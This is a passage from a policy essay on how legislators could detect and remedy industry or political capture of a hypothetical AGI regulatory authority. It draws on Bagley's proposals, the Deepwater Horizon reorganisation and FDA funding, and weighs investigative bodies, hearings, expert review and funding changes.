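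Political orders are easy to mistake for capture. In his testimony, Bagley quotes two scholars who said that the Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1980s was "not so much captured by industry as donated to it by the Reagan administration". Reagan's views on regulation were well known, so industry may not have needed to ask for favorable treatment. If a developer asked for an order, the investigator should treat it as possible industry capture through the president. Developers may also have asked for a weak law, so the investigator should check its drafts too.

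Changes of leadership are also worth checking. Moss and Carpenter report a study of American mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that political appointees measurably affected the regulator's actions beyond the industry's influence.

Congress can make political orders easier to detect. Richardson (2020) describes laws that let agencies give Congress their own views without White House interference. If the testers' recommendations went to Congress in this way, legislators could compare them with the final decisions.

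### Who should investigate

In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley proposes a permanent body to look for capture across the federal government, because the existing watchdogs were not set up to do so. The Government Accountability Office usually acts at the request of congressional committees, whose members may be helping the industry. Inspectors general can see almost any document in their agencies, but they concentrate on fraud and waste and rarely look at pressure that comes through politicians. Bagley called them "fiercely independent" in 2010, but Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) devote part of an article to the threat to their independence and effectiveness.

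The investigators Bagley proposes would read emails, trace money, interview civil servants and ask why an agency had dropped a case. Most would come from inspectors general's offices or have experience investigating white-collar crime, and they would work with lawyers and experts on enforcement. Because the body would cover many industries, no single industry could easily dominate it. Bagley sees a modest risk that it would suspect capture too readily and frighten officials out of talking to companies at all.

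The body would borrow staff from the agencies when it needed knowledge of a particular field. This is harder in AI, where the borrowed experts might be investigating their colleagues or a former employer. But most of the work requires no knowledge of AI. An ordinary detective can compare two drafts or find out who attended a meeting. In the invented case, the only technical question was whether ten models met a written standard. A foreign institute such as UK AISI could answer it, and so could a university team, although Carpenter warns in ProMarket that universities increasingly rely on corporate money.

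Two teams could also test the models separately, one with former OpenAI staff and the other with former Google staff. If they agreed, that would be fairly convincing evidence about a single model, but less convincing about a standard that both companies wanted to relax.

Bagley would put the new body in the White House, where its reports would attract attention. He accepts that a president could block an investigation, but replies that a hostile president would ignore the body wherever it was. This reply is not very reassuring for AI, because White House officials reportedly told the American testing centre to stop publishing. Those officials would be among the people to investigate, and a body outside their control could at least publish its findings. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to examine the White House's part and leave Congress's own part to the new body, so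 that neither would investigate the institution it answers to.

### Making legislators act on the findings

Legislators can act without proof of capture. If testers were overruled, that is enough reason to order a retest. If the model fails, legislators can justifiably suspend it, because it is dangerous whatever the reason for its approval. But they should ask for evidence of why the authority failed before taking away its powers, because otherwise they could break up a body that only needed more staff.

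Congress may not act without a push, so Bagley suggests requiring a committee to hold a public hearing on each report of capture within a set time, and requiring the executive branch to say how it will respond. If these requirements failed, the investigating body's proposals could take effect automatically unless Congress objected. The 2010 health-care law created a commission on Medicare payments with a similar power, but Congress abolished it in 2018, before it had any members, so legislators can evidently escape such a commitment. Bagley would try hearings first, partly because automatic reforms would give the investigators enormous power.

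### Changing who decides

If a developer has captured the head of the authority, the legislature could require outside experts to review every approval that overrules the testers. The FDA's advisory committee on the drug Aduhelm could only advise, and the FDA ignored it. These experts would be harder to ignore if their objection delayed the release until the head answered it in public.

Courts can also overturn a badly reasoned decision, and Moss and Carpenter report Elizabeth Magill's argument that judges with life tenure are usually harder to capture. But a court can act only after someone with the right to sue brings a case. A developer will readily challenge a refusal, while people endangered by an approved model may have no right to sue unless the statute gives them one.

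A government can also move a regulator's powers elsewhere. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Obama administration split the offshore-drilling regulator into three agencies, each with one mission. It did this under a reorganisation plan from 1950, without a new law. Bagley notes that a similar plan covers the Commerce Department, so a president might be able to rearrange an AI regulator there just as easily. A president who sided with the developers could use the same power to break up a strict regulator.

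Splitting an AGI authority with 150 specialists into three agencies would also leave each with only about 50. Moss and Carpenter cite the theory that several regulators are harder to corrupt because each holds only part of the information, but they warn that in a complex field the division may make each one more dependent on the industry. In the invented case, the testers were mostly right and the problem was the head, so it would be better to keep the testers together and give someone else the final decision.

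Sometimes the regulator's funding needs to change. Bagley told the Senate that two federal banking agencies depended on fees from banks that could choose a different regulator, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. He recommended paying for them from general government funds. Companies also pay nearly half the FDA's budget, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) considers corporate capture and political interference at the agency together. An AGI authority that depended on developers' fees might also need to be moved to general government funds. But if the investigation found that developers had been working through Congress, making the authority ask Congress for money every year would give the developers more influence over it.
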